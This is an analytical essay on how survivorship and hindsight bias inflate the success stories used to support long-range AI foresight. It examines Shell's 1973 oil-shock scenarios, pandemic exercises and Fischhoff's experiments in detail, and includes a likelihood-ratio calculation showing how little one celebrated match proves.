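# Survivorship and Hindsight Bias in the Success Stories Behind Long-Range AI Foresight

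## How a list of successes can mislead

Foresight is organised work on possible futures, meant to improve present decisions. Companies, armed forces and governments have practised it since the mid-twentieth century, and its reputation rests mostly on a few episodes. Planners at the oil company Shell described a supply crisis before the 1973 embargo. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, analysed hypothetical nuclear wars and later tried to describe the year 2000. In October 2019, officials, executives and academics met in New York to rehearse a coronavirus pandemic, two months before China reported an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

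People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the same methods. They write AI risk scenarios, which describe how advanced AI could lead to serious harm and are meant to inform decisions, and they run exercises in which officials respond to invented AI crises. Most of these scenarios describe years that are still in the future, so any track record has to come from older work. How persuasive the older successes should be depends on how they became famous and how many similar efforts did not.

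### Forecasts, scenarios and exercises

A forecast states that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, by a stated time, after which anyone can check it. A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, usually one of a set and often with no probability attached. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites Kahn and Anthony Wiener's definition of a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. It also lists what practitioners ask of a scenario. A scenario should be possible, hang together, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure. These criteria do not require a scenario to be likely. In a tabletop exercise, which normally starts from a scenario, officials or experts rehearse their responses to an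 invented crisis by talking them through.

Official bodies define foresight slightly differently. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) defines strategic foresight as an organised and open study of several possible futures to help people make decisions. It excludes forecasting, on the ground that forecasters look for the single correct future. The British Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) defines foresight more loosely as the application of specific tools, such as scenarios and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). In practice, people mix forecasting with these tools. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that planners treat even numerical forecasts of AI progress as material for scenarios. It makes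 sense to count forecasts as one foresight tool among several, as long as nobody grades a scenario as if it were a forecast.

People grade scenarios as predictions mostly when they come true. Planners get credit for foresight if the world comes to resemble one of their scenarios, but if it doesn't, they can correctly reply that they never made a prediction. Each response is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that the method's record can include successes and never failures.

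### How the successes enter the case for AI scenarios

The Shell story shows this pattern. *Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) tells it under a headline about how Shell "anticipated" the oil crisis, and its account of the crisis ends with the company ready to act. The article also stresses that Shell's planners never set out to predict anything and wanted to change how managers thought. Both claims can be true, but the headline emphasizes the match between a scenario and an event. *Scenario planning*, a review on the forum LessWrong, is more guarded, reporting only that the method "is claimed" to have helped Shell cope better than its competitors.

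Explicit arguments from past warnings to AI are surprisingly hard to find, but *The Prep Window*, a chapter of a self-published online book, makes one. It lists warnings that came before Covid-19, including Bill Gates's 2015 talk on epidemics, notes that most of the world ignored them, and concludes that people should not repeat the mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). The book has little authority, but its argument is a useful example because it is so simple. Experts warned of a pandemic, the warning came true, and now experts are warning about AGI. The argument does not consider warnings that did not come true.

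*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) takes far more care. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future and warned against picking only those whose major correct predictions had made them famous. Karnofsky therefore picked three science-fiction writers who were famous for their stories, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned a team to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. He judged the results good enough to support taking forecasts about transformative AI seriously. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Despite their different verdicts, both writers accepted that the selection of cases comes first.

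The institutions that now produce AI scenarios mostly borrow the method without citing its success stories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, names a RAND study, Shell's 2025 energy scenarios and the climate panel IPCC's socio-economic pathways as models for its own scenarios. It took from RAND a way to test AI trajectories against outside shocks, and from Shell the practice of tying a narrative to quantities. It does not claim that any of the three foresaw anything, and it describes its own scenarios as "not predictive". *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that a Canadian policy institute held with the government's Privy Council Office. It argues that because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, officials should ask what they would do in each of several futures, including unlikely ones. *Scenario Scrutiny for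 AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, recommends using scenarios to test policy proposals, because a concrete story forces the proposer to explain what happens next.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting because experts disagree widely about AI and forecasters do not do much better. Forecasters struggle partly because they lack a reference class, a group of similar past cases from which to take a base rate (how often something happens in such cases). This is a fair reason to try scenarios, but the weakness of forecasting is not evidence that scenarios work. The argument from uncertainty has the same gap. It establishes that more than one future deserves thought, but not whether people who write and discuss scenarios go on to make better decisions. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence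 mixed on a narrower benefit, whether scenario planning corrects biases such as tunnel vision. Showing that scenario planning works eventually requires results, and the easiest results to find are the famous successes.

### Survivorship bias and hindsight bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a method by the cases that remain visible after failures have dropped out of view. For example, the worst mutual funds close and disappear from the tables, so the average return of the funds still listed overstates the industry's performance. The same thing can happen in foresight without anyone hiding the failures, because journalists, teachers and consultants have no reason to bring up a scenario that resembles nothing in the later world.

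The New York exercise, Event 201, became famous this way. In *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, Stern counts it as one of dozens of pandemic war games in the two decades before Covid-19, and notes that the flood of articles about them came in mid-2020, after the pandemic had begun. If influenza had caused the pandemic, reporters would have written about a different exercise.

Hindsight bias affects the reader rather than the archive. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. In the founding experiments, published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people read a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the 1814 fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the episode ended. Four other groups each read that a different one of the outcomes had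 occurred, so most of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

People who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. False reports also raised estimates. People who believed a report that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with about 21% among those who did not know the outcome. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant. Someone rereading an old planning document may therefore see a paragraph that nobody stressed at the time as its central message.

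Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore an outcome they already knew. In the second experiment, he asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and in the third, to guess how others who did not know it had answered. In both, they overestimated how much a person could have known in advance and were largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them.

Fischhoff's study with Ruth Beyth is closer to real foresight, because the subjects made predictions. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow, including whether he would meet Mao. After the trips, the researchers asked them without warning to recall or reconstruct their estimates. After three to six months, 84% of them remembered giving higher probabilities than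 they really had to events they believed had happened. They also remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, though this error was smaller. *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) gives the example of people who had thought the meeting with Mao unlikely but later recalled having thought it likely. A planner who says thirty years later "we saw it coming" may likewise be sincere but misremembering.

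Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people who do not. Some of the measured effect may itself reflect survivorship bias, since studies that find nothing are harder to find. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper, one successful and two failed. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication, failed to reproduce the result and concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Many other designs support the general tendency, so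 these failures do not refute it, but they are a good reason not to discount every success story by a fixed amount.

Hindsight also distorts how we judge people who ignored a warning. *Hindsight*, an early research report on the subject, describes how, after a misfortune, people usually find a culprit, and critics judge the culprit's decision foolish because they know how things turned out. When a warning proves right, those who ignored it look negligent, even if it was one of many at the time that were equally well argued. Telling people about the bias does little to remove it. Dated documents are a better protection because, unlike memories, they don't change once the outcome is known.

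### What one famous match is worth

A small calculation shows how much we can learn from a single success. Suppose organisations have run 1,000 foresight exercises. Each has a 1% chance of strikingly matching later events by luck if the method has no skill, and a 3% chance if it has skill. We would then expect about 10 striking matches without skill and about 30 with it.

Someone who hears of one celebrated match can weigh it with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If each of the 1,000 exercises has a 1% chance of matching by luck, the chance that they all miss is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. At least one match is therefore 99.996% certain without any skill and slightly more certain with it, so the ratio is about 1.00004. A person who thought skill and luck equally probable before hearing the story should still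 think them about equally probable afterwards.

With a full count of exactly *k* matches in 1,000, by contrast, the likelihood ratio in favour of skill is 3^*k* × (0.97/0.99)^(1000−*k*). Each match triples the odds on skill, and each miss reduces them by about 2%.

| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio, skill to luck |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 1,000 exercises matched | 1.00004 to 1 |
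| One exercise, chosen before the outcome, matched | 3 to 1 |
| Exactly 10 of the 1,000 matched | 1 to 10,000 |
| Exactly 18 matched | 0.77 to 1 |
| Exactly 30 matched | 520,000 to 1 |

The top two rows can describe the same exercise and the same event, differing only in how the case reached the observer. The odds on skill triple if somebody picked the exercise in advance and it then matched, but they hardly change if people are discussing the exercise only because it matched. A success also deserves more credit when it comes from a smaller pool. With 50 exercises instead of 1,000, seeing at least one match would favour skill by about two to one.

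The half-million-to-one figure is generous in two respects. It assumes that the matches are independent, and real ones often are not. Thirty pandemic exercises that all resemble one pandemic are nearer to one success than to thirty. It also assumes that the standard for a "striking match" stays fixed, but hindsight bias can loosen that standard. If graders who know the outcome accept looser resemblances, and the luck rate rises from 1% to 3%, then luck alone would be expected to produce 30 matches. Event 201 has already been judged somewhat in this way. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* called both the timing and the choice of a coronavirus "prescient". But in the same article, Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum said the exercise was named for the roughly 200 epidemic events the world sees each year, one of which would eventually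 cause a pandemic. That is a sensible argument from a base rate, but it does not predict when that pandemic would occur.

Few people report how many scenarios they produced as well as how many came true, but Abdelwahed and colleagues did. They wrote a program that generates scenarios automatically and gave it data on six countries as of 1 January 2021. It produced eight storylines, which together put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. Three wars broke out among the six countries by the start of 2026, and the storylines included all three. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But random drawing is a weak baseline, since anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have started with the pairs that were already hostile. The researchers also published in October 2026, when the outcomes were already known. Readers can raise these objections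 because the researchers reported the full count, which celebrated success stories usually omit.

The number of tries is larger than the number of exercises, because most exercises contain several storylines. Wilkinson and Kupers (Harvard Business Review, 2013) put Shell's output since 1971 at 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates, besides many narrower ones. The number of AI scenarios is catching up quickly. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, which allow 512 combinations, and reduced them to about ten typical scenarios. Girven, of RAND, reports 52 sessions in one year, each using one of nine AGI crisis scenarios. With so many groups at work, somebody in ten years will almost certainly be able to point to a document from the mid-2020s that looks uncannily accurate, whether or not the methods have any skill.

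None of this counts against foresight. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a method with real skill would also produce a few famous stories and many forgotten reports. The calculation also considers only the fact of a match, and a single case can show more than that. A case documented with minutes, budgets and dated memos may show how a scenario changed a decision and what the decision was worth, and one such case is enough to prove that a scenario can usefully change a decision. Measuring how often this happens requires a complete record, meaning a set of forecasts or scenarios that were fixed before the outcomes were known and then all graded, including the misses.

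### Four questions for every story

To find out whether a celebrated case has that kind of detail behind it, four questions are enough.

Evidence of what the planners predicted has to come from documents dated before the event, because the Nixon study shows that people's memories of their forecasts can change within six months. The event, its cause and its date should also be checked separately, since a planner may predict the event but get the cause wrong, or foresee the cause but miss the date by a decade.

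A list of successes can leave out other scenarios in the same set, other sets by the same people, and the work of forgotten rivals who used the same method. The omitted work can include false alarms, which are warnings of events that did not occur in the period or at the scale stated.

An accurate scenario may not have influenced anyone, since many accurate documents go unread. Where an organisation did act, the scenario deserves credit only if the organisation would otherwise have acted differently or later. Executives often use a scenario to support a plan they already favour, and a scenario used this way has achieved less than one that changed their minds.

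Another question is whether the action's benefits outweighed the staff time and the preparations for crises that never came. The fair comparison is with similar organisations that did not take such action. How probable a scenario must be to justify preparing for it is a separate calculation. Work that fails the earlier questions can still pass this one. If officials prepare for the wrong disaster and the supplies turn out to be useful in a different one, the preparation was still worthwhile, even though the scenario matched nothing that happened.

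## Shell and the 1973 oil shock

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights. By 17 October, Arab oil ministers meeting in Kuwait had agreed to raise prices, cut production and embargo the countries they considered Israel's allies. The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within weeks, and a global recession followed.

The usual account of how Shell anticipated the oil shock comes from Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), a Harvard Business Review article by the French economist who had led the company's scenario work. According to Wack, Shell planned in the 1960s with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Longer studies suggested that oil would soon turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, so in 1971 the company began experimenting with scenarios, a method Wack had met in the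 work of Herman Kahn. The first set left managers unmoved. A second set, in September 1972, caught top management's attention, and during 1973 the planners stopped treating a sharp price rise as one possibility among several. They told the managers who found, refined and shipped the oil to prepare for it. Some still doubted, but Wack writes that "the events of October soon made them believers".

Wack wrote that the 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975 rather than 1973, and that in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Both admissions weaken his story, so they are probably reliable. Later versions are less careful. For example, the overview in Shell's anniversary booklet (Shell, 2013) opens with the statement that the crisis shocked the global economy but "Shell wasn't" shocked.

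### The documents in order

In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, goes through the company's scenario books by date and title, often with page numbers. Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) draws on Wack's own papers in Oxford and on British government files. With these two sources, readers can trace what the planners wrote before October 1973.

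In January 1971 the planners produced a study that already had a section on how to write scenarios. According to Jefferson, they apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Jefferson reports these ceilings as prices, but the study's full title, given in the references of *Oil scenarios for long-term business planning* (Jefferson and Voudouris, 2011), shows that its subject was "government take", the money that a producing state collected on each barrel. If the ceilings were on the take, the prices the planners had in mind were somewhat higher.

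The first scenarios followed within months. Ted Newland, the planner who had started Shell's long-term studies, and his colleague Henk Alkema sent senior executives a set on oil prices by mid-1971, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), and the team finished its first formal round that November. Wack describes four scenarios: a continuation of existing trends, a tripling of the government take, slow economic growth, and a larger share for coal and nuclear power. In all four, the producers took more money after 1975, when the Tehran price agreement between the oil companies and the Gulf states was due for renegotiation. Turnbull counts three scenarios in a presentation of June 1971. He and Wack agree that the executives did nothing with the scenarios.

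British government minutes record what Shell was telling outsiders at this point. On 5 October 1971 Sir David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, met the prime minister, Edward Heath. Victor Rothschild, Shell's recently retired research director, was also there. He now ran the government's think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS). Barran and Rothschild warned Heath of "a major world energy crisis between ten and twenty-five years from now", but the crisis began two years later.

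Wack's September 1972 presentation lasted three hours and contained six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, oil ran short around 1975, and either private companies solved the problem, governments solved it, or no one did and an energy crisis followed. In the B family, enough oil somehow became available. According to Shell's booklet, the 1972 scenarios included a warning of a price rise "which may take place at any moment in the next few years". That wording fits the 1973 shock better than the 1975 date does.

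The scenario book of January 1973 put these six futures in writing. In all three A scenarios, price and supply broke with the past before 1980, and in the worst of them, "Energy Crisis", the price reached $6.15. In May 1973 the team followed with a 38-page report on oil and the world economy, known informally as the Pink Book. The report focused on one scenario, which it described as a threat to the industrial countries, and urged governments to attend to energy policy immediately. Wilkinson and Kupers mention two more scenarios, about the likelihood of a shortage, that came nine months after the January set, which would be around October, the month of the embargo.

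The warning, then, was on paper before the event, but the planners' certainty is harder to find there. Wack wrote in 1985 that by 1973 he and his colleagues regarded the break as predetermined, and that "we knew it would happen". The Pink Book, written five months before the embargo, conceded that its scenario was "an extreme assumption". The planners wrote it with governments in mind and may have hedged for that audience. Still, Wack remembered more certainty than the document records, as Fischhoff and Beyth's subjects did after Nixon's trips.

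The story's best-known image has a similar problem, because the surviving version dates from after the embargo. Wack presents the 1973 scenarios as a river that runs into rapids, and says that Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand knew what "the rapids" meant. Jefferson dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Turnbull could not find the original 1973 planning report in Wack's archive and had to take the river diagram from the 1974 book, which summarises that report. People who attended the 1972 presentation do remember a forking river, so the picture may be as old as Wack says.

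### How close the prices came

Shell says oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel "in a matter of weeks", while Cabanes and colleagues give a rise from $4 to $16. In both cases the price roughly quadrupled, as the historian Nuno Luis Madureira also reports in Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*. Shell's numbers fit the other evidence better, since the CPRS started from $2.20 in May 1973. About $11 is therefore a reasonable figure for January 1974.

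| Written before the embargo | Price per barrel | Share of the actual rise from $2.50 to $11 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 study, ceiling for 1975 | $2.75 | 3%, if this was a price |
| Shell planners' projection for 1975, as Madureira reports it | $5 | 29% |
| January 1973 book, highest scenario | $6.15 | 43% |
| CPRS report of May 1973, worst case | $9 | 76% |

Even the most alarming scenario in Shell's January 1973 book projected less than half of the rise in the oil price. Madureira concludes that nobody came close to guessing the size of the rise, which he puts at more than 37 standard deviations measured against past price changes. He seems to have overlooked the CPRS, whose May 1973 report had cases at $3.75, $6 and $9. Rothschild also told ministers that the price might quadruple. The best documented figure, which was the top of a very wide range, therefore came from a government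 office, though one led by a former Shell director and clearly influenced by Shell's scenarios.

Retellings have moved the forecast figures closer to what happened. Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, *The man who saw the future*, says that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned of prices as high as $10. They may have said this aloud, but they did not put it in the January book. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) says that one scenario anticipated the "tripling" of prices after the war, which slightly overstates the scenario's forecast and understates the actual increase.

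Jefferson's article needs the same scrutiny because it mixes evidence from documents with memories. The titles, dates, prices and page numbers come from Shell's own documents. But he also recalls that he once gave Barran a best guess of $10 to $12, and that events turned out "pretty much as I, and Sir David, had expected". He cites no dated paper for either statement, so the guess can't go in the table, even though he may remember it exactly. He warns that these are personal memories, which differ from those of some other people involved. At least one must be wrong, because he describes most of the scenario team in early 1974 as very mindful of *Our Common Future*, the Brundtland Commission's report, which came out in 1987.

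### How the planners reasoned

The planners' reasoning was better than their numbers. Wack separated uncertainties about the future from "predetermined elements", events that had already happened, or almost certainly would, but whose consequences had not yet arrived. In his example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges basin, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that and Benares two days later. Anyone who knows about the rain can forecast the flood downstream.

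Shell's planners saw that growing demand would soon leave the oil industry with virtually no spare capacity, which it had used until then to cover every small crisis. For years imports had risen by about a million barrels a day each year, and later by two million, and the planners expected faster growth in the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, the American natural gas supply had stopped growing in 1972, and nuclear plants were being built too slowly to fill the gap. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year, and its oil demand by some 20%. Most producing countries would reach the technical limit of their capacity by 1976.

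A few Gulf countries could still pump more, so Wack's team considered whether each of them would want to. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, after which its government would do better to push for higher prices than for higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income. The oil companies' plans implied Saudi production of 20 million barrels a day by 1985, and the team concluded that no Saudi government could justify it. Sheikh Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, said early in 1972 that his country might find it more profitable to leave crude in the ground than to put the money in the bank. A higher price might therefore bring less oil to the market, because a country that already earned more than it could spend had no reason to sell more when prices rose.

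The B scenarios were meant to make managers test the alternative. One, which the team called "three miracles", assumed business as usual until 1985 and spelled out what that required. Explorers would have to find enough new oil in every major province at once. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each province. If the provinces were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3% for three provinces and about 0.2% for five. The producers would also have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. Because no spare capacity would be left, the world would have to get through the whole period without a war in the region, an accident or an unexpected peak in demand. Managers who wanted to keep building refineries and ordering tankers as before had to believe that all of this would happen.

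Shell's planners committed themselves to a direction and could have been wrong, which matters for the complaint that a set of scenarios can never miss. If Wack had given six futures equal weight, an oil crisis in one of them would prove little. But by his account, the team regarded the A family of scenarios as the most likely outcome, and Shell asked its main operating companies to test their strategies against two A scenarios, with a B scenario only as a check.

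How much credit Shell's planners deserve for identifying the cause of the shock depends on what it was, which historians and economists dispute. If Egyptian and Saudi war aims drove events, the planners were partly lucky. They had tied the break to a contract renegotiation in 1975 and given political events a small role, while Egypt prepared its attack in secret between April and October 1972. Economists such as Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argue instead that demand had outgrown supply and that long-term contracts had held the price down until late 1973. If so, the planners had identified the real cause, and the war mainly determined when the shock came. The failure of the 1967 Arab embargo counts in the planners' favour, because anger at Israel's supporters was present then too, but the market was not yet short of oil.

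Madureira's account of the producers also supports the planners. Libya cut its output from 3.7 to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months in 1970, and Kuwait froze its production in 1972 after alarm about its reserves. Saudi Arabia fits less easily, because it more than doubled production between January 1970 and September 1973. But by March 1973 falling pressure in its fields was already disrupting plans for further increases, and the government was warning the operating company to restrain production.

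One premise held up less well. The planners doubted that the exporting countries could spend the extra revenue quickly, which Madureira lists among their mistakes. They also underestimated the damage to the wider economy. Wack reports that they simulated the oil shock at different points in the business cycle and prepared for a serious decline, but Jefferson found the estimates of growth and inflation circulating at Shell in January 1974 too optimistic.

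### Akins and Adelman

James Akins, who directed the office of fuels and energy at the US State Department, reached much the same conclusion without writing scenarios. He spoke fluent Arabic, knew the Gulf governments at first hand and based his argument on recent history. Inflation and a falling dollar were reducing the value of producers' earnings, some producers already had more money than they could use, and the Arab ruling class increasingly favoured conserving oil. American support for Israel added to the strain. Akins argued that producing more oil no longer served Arab interests, and he expected a break with the past. He published the argument in Foreign Affairs in April 1973 as "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here". According to Madureira, his price projections matched those of Shell's planners, at $5 for 1975 and $7 or $8 for 1985, and he made the same mistakes about the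 size and date of the price rise.

Others also foresaw parts of the crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) mentions a BP study from around 1967 that predicted OPEC, the exporters' organisation, would restrict supply. BP also warned Heath. In December 1971, French state planners thought a major crisis was probable between 1975 and 1990. Kleiner writes that everybody in the oil industry knew change was coming but nobody was prepared to act.

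If so many people could see trouble ahead, the scenario method was not needed to see it. Akins worked it out with good contacts and a knowledge of history. The match between the 1972 scenarios and the events of 1973 is therefore weak evidence for the method. This doesn't undermine Wack's main claim, because he said the purpose of scenarios was to change how managers thought, and he judged his early sets by whether anyone acted on them. Better evidence for the method, if there is any, would be found in the decisions managers made.

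Many well-informed people expected the opposite. The economist Morris Adelman, perhaps the most influential oil expert of the time, argued in *The World Petroleum Market*, published around 1972, that prices would fall over the long run. He considered OPEC a weak cartel and expected its members to undercut one another once they sold their own oil instead of taxing the companies. Official European estimates were similar, putting the 1985 price at $3 to $4.50 in 1971 dollars. The British Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry also thought prices would probably fall.

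Adelman and those who followed him assumed that the producers needed to sell large volumes of oil. Yet a country that cuts its output by a quarter while the price quadruples earns three times as much. Such a cut is profitable whenever buyers cannot quickly switch to something else and no rival has spare oil to sell, which was the situation Shell's planners had described. Madureira finds it surprising that Western analysts hardly considered this possibility.

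They had reasons for their confidence, even though it looks foolish now. The 1967 embargo had failed, cartels often break up, and oil had been plentiful for most of their careers. Adelman's mechanism eventually operated. OPEC's unity gave way in the 1980s and oil prices collapsed in 1986, though from a far higher level. An executive who read both Adelman and Akins in the spring of 1973 had two serious arguments, and the clearest way to decide between them was to find out how much spare capacity was left.

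### What Shell did with the warning

After the 1972 presentation, Shell's top management decided to use scenarios more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. Turnbull argues that Shell had its own reasons for the warnings. It feared nationalisation and heavy regulation, and wanted consuming countries to save energy and develop other fuels to weaken OPEC's hold on them. Self-interested warnings can still be correct, but Shell was also using these documents to promote a policy.

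The warnings achieved little before the embargo. When Rothschild sent a gloomy briefing in November 1971, Heath set it aside because he feared it would confuse his ministers. The CPRS report of May 1973 sensibly recommended ending closures of coal mines and of power stations that could burn either coal or oil, but the embargo was only five months away. Wack's team concluded from its talks with governments that they would react only after a crisis had begun. Shell's head of planning, Jimmy Davidson, presented the company's advice in Whitehall on 6 December 1973, during the crisis, and later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of it.

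Some Shell managers feared preparing for a crisis that might not come. In response, the planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the break arrived 5 or 15 years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Five years was the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and 15 the time to pay it off. This is a good use of a scenario because it estimates the consequences of a false alarm in advance.

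The same five years limit what the 1972 scenarios could have achieved by October 1973. Only 13 months separated Wack's presentation from the embargo. At the typical pace, a plant that Shell ordered the day after the presentation would have opened in 1977. Work on existing refineries could go faster, but the quickest gains had to come from cancelling or postponing projects, and from managers understanding the crisis quickly once it had begun. Wack's own account fits this. He wrote that his team could appreciate the power of scenarios only when the embargo began. The one large change he describes is organisational. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to decide, which he says helped them adjust faster in the years that followed. His article includes the advice to refiners and shippers that they were about to become a low-growth industry, but it does not list any refineries or tankers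 that Shell did without as a result.

The most specific refinery story concerns Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refining. Cabanes and colleagues take it from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden, a later head of the scenario team. Choufoer reasoned that customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas, while motorists had no substitute for petrol. If crude became expensive, a refiner should therefore sell less of the heavy product and convert more of it into light products through cracking. He proposed a large and very costly expansion of cracking capacity, which would be very profitable if prices jumped. It was a good idea, and the scenarios probably helped him win approval. But Cabanes and colleagues write that the scenarios gave support to "his idea", which suggests that he had thought of it already. In that case, the planners deserve credit for getting a colleague's plan accepted,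 perhaps sooner than it would have been, and much of the new capacity is very unlikely to have been running when the price rose.

According to Shell's anniversary booklet, the 1973 scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and installations or decided not to replace them. That is plausible for a firm of Shell's size in a decade when demand for oil fell far short of forecasts. But the booklet gives no calculation and does not say which of the sales Shell would have made anyway once the price of oil had quadrupled and every refiner had too much capacity. Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected strategy at all. Bretton Fosbrook doubts it and regards the method as more a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull, who has read Wack's papers, thinks the scenarios did influence the company, and his best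 evidence is that Shell invested in other sources of energy.

The largest failure came from that same policy. The planners had argued since 1967 that Shell should move into coal and nuclear power, and in one of the 1971 scenarios both supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, the nuclear business of Gulf Oil, which had developed a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Jefferson traces the purchase to the expectation in the January 1971 study that higher oil prices would bring other fuels to market. The price of oil then rose much further than Shell had imagined, which should have been ideal for a competing fuel. But Shell concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981.

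The planners had been right about oil, but Shell still lost money on a decision that followed from their work, because that decision also depended on reactor costs and construction times. Jefferson says some people had pointed to the long construction times as early as 1971, but he had not yet joined the company and cites no document. By June 1975 Shell's own scenario team was reporting that customers were deferring or cancelling nuclear plants and that the world's alternative energy programmes were mostly "empty words and paper tigers", but the company kept its stake for another six years.

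It would be a mistake to call the purchase foolish only because it failed, or the refinery policy wise only because the price went up. But the evidence linking each decision to the scenarios is a later account. Van der Heijden provides the one for the refineries. For the nuclear investment, Davidson recalled that Newland's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's move into coal and nuclear power. Anyone who accepts the first account should accept the second. Turnbull, however, credits the same diversification with paying for some of the geophysical research that helped Shell and Esso find the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. The discovery came a year before Wack's famous presentation and may have been worth more to Shell than any scenario.

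## Shell's later record and the making of its reputation

Pierre Wack and Ted Newland remained Shell's most senior scenario planners until they retired in 1982. Most retellings end with the embargo, but according to Jefferson, the team produced nine more rounds of scenarios between October 1974 and March 1981. Anyone who treats the 1972 scenarios as a sign of skill should also count these later rounds.

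### The 1970s after the embargo

The October 1974 book set out two long-term futures. In "A New Belle Epoque", named after the peaceful and prosperous decades around 1900, confident companies and free trade restored fast growth. In "World of Internal Contradictions", growth stayed low while governments intervened more and countries put their own interests first. Wack and Newland took the optimistic scenario seriously, but Jefferson recalls that the rest of the team thought the gloomy one more realistic. The sceptics were right, and Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) write in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that by 1976–1978 the growth rate people had once regarded as the minimum had become the maximum.

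The set as a whole deserves little credit for this, because one world of fast growth and one of slow growth will cover almost any decade. Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell*, traces the contrast to Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, from which Shell's planners had borrowed it for a 1967 study. They took a bigger risk in 1975 with a scenario called "Constrained Growth", which described an unusually slow recovery when many people expected a quick one. Jefferson remembers using this work to persuade Shell's chemicals planners, who were considering a major expansion, that the encouraging signs came from customers rebuilding their stocks and not from a general recovery.

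Shell's planners expected far too much growth in nuclear power. In January 1976 they expected it to supply nearly half of all electricity by 1990, though they added a "nuclear disappointment" case. Four months later they projected that nuclear energy would triple by 1980. They didn't give up on rapid growth until June 1978, because plants took too long to build. By then Shell had owned half of Gulf's nuclear business for five years. Nuclear power's share of world electricity has never exceeded about 18%.

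Shell's record on coal is harder to score. Jefferson says that enthusiasm for coal was waning by 1975. But according to DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023), a film Shell made in 1981 left viewers in little doubt that only coal could carry the world safely into the next century. Either the planners' misgivings had not reached the people who made Shell's films, or they were weaker than Jefferson remembers.

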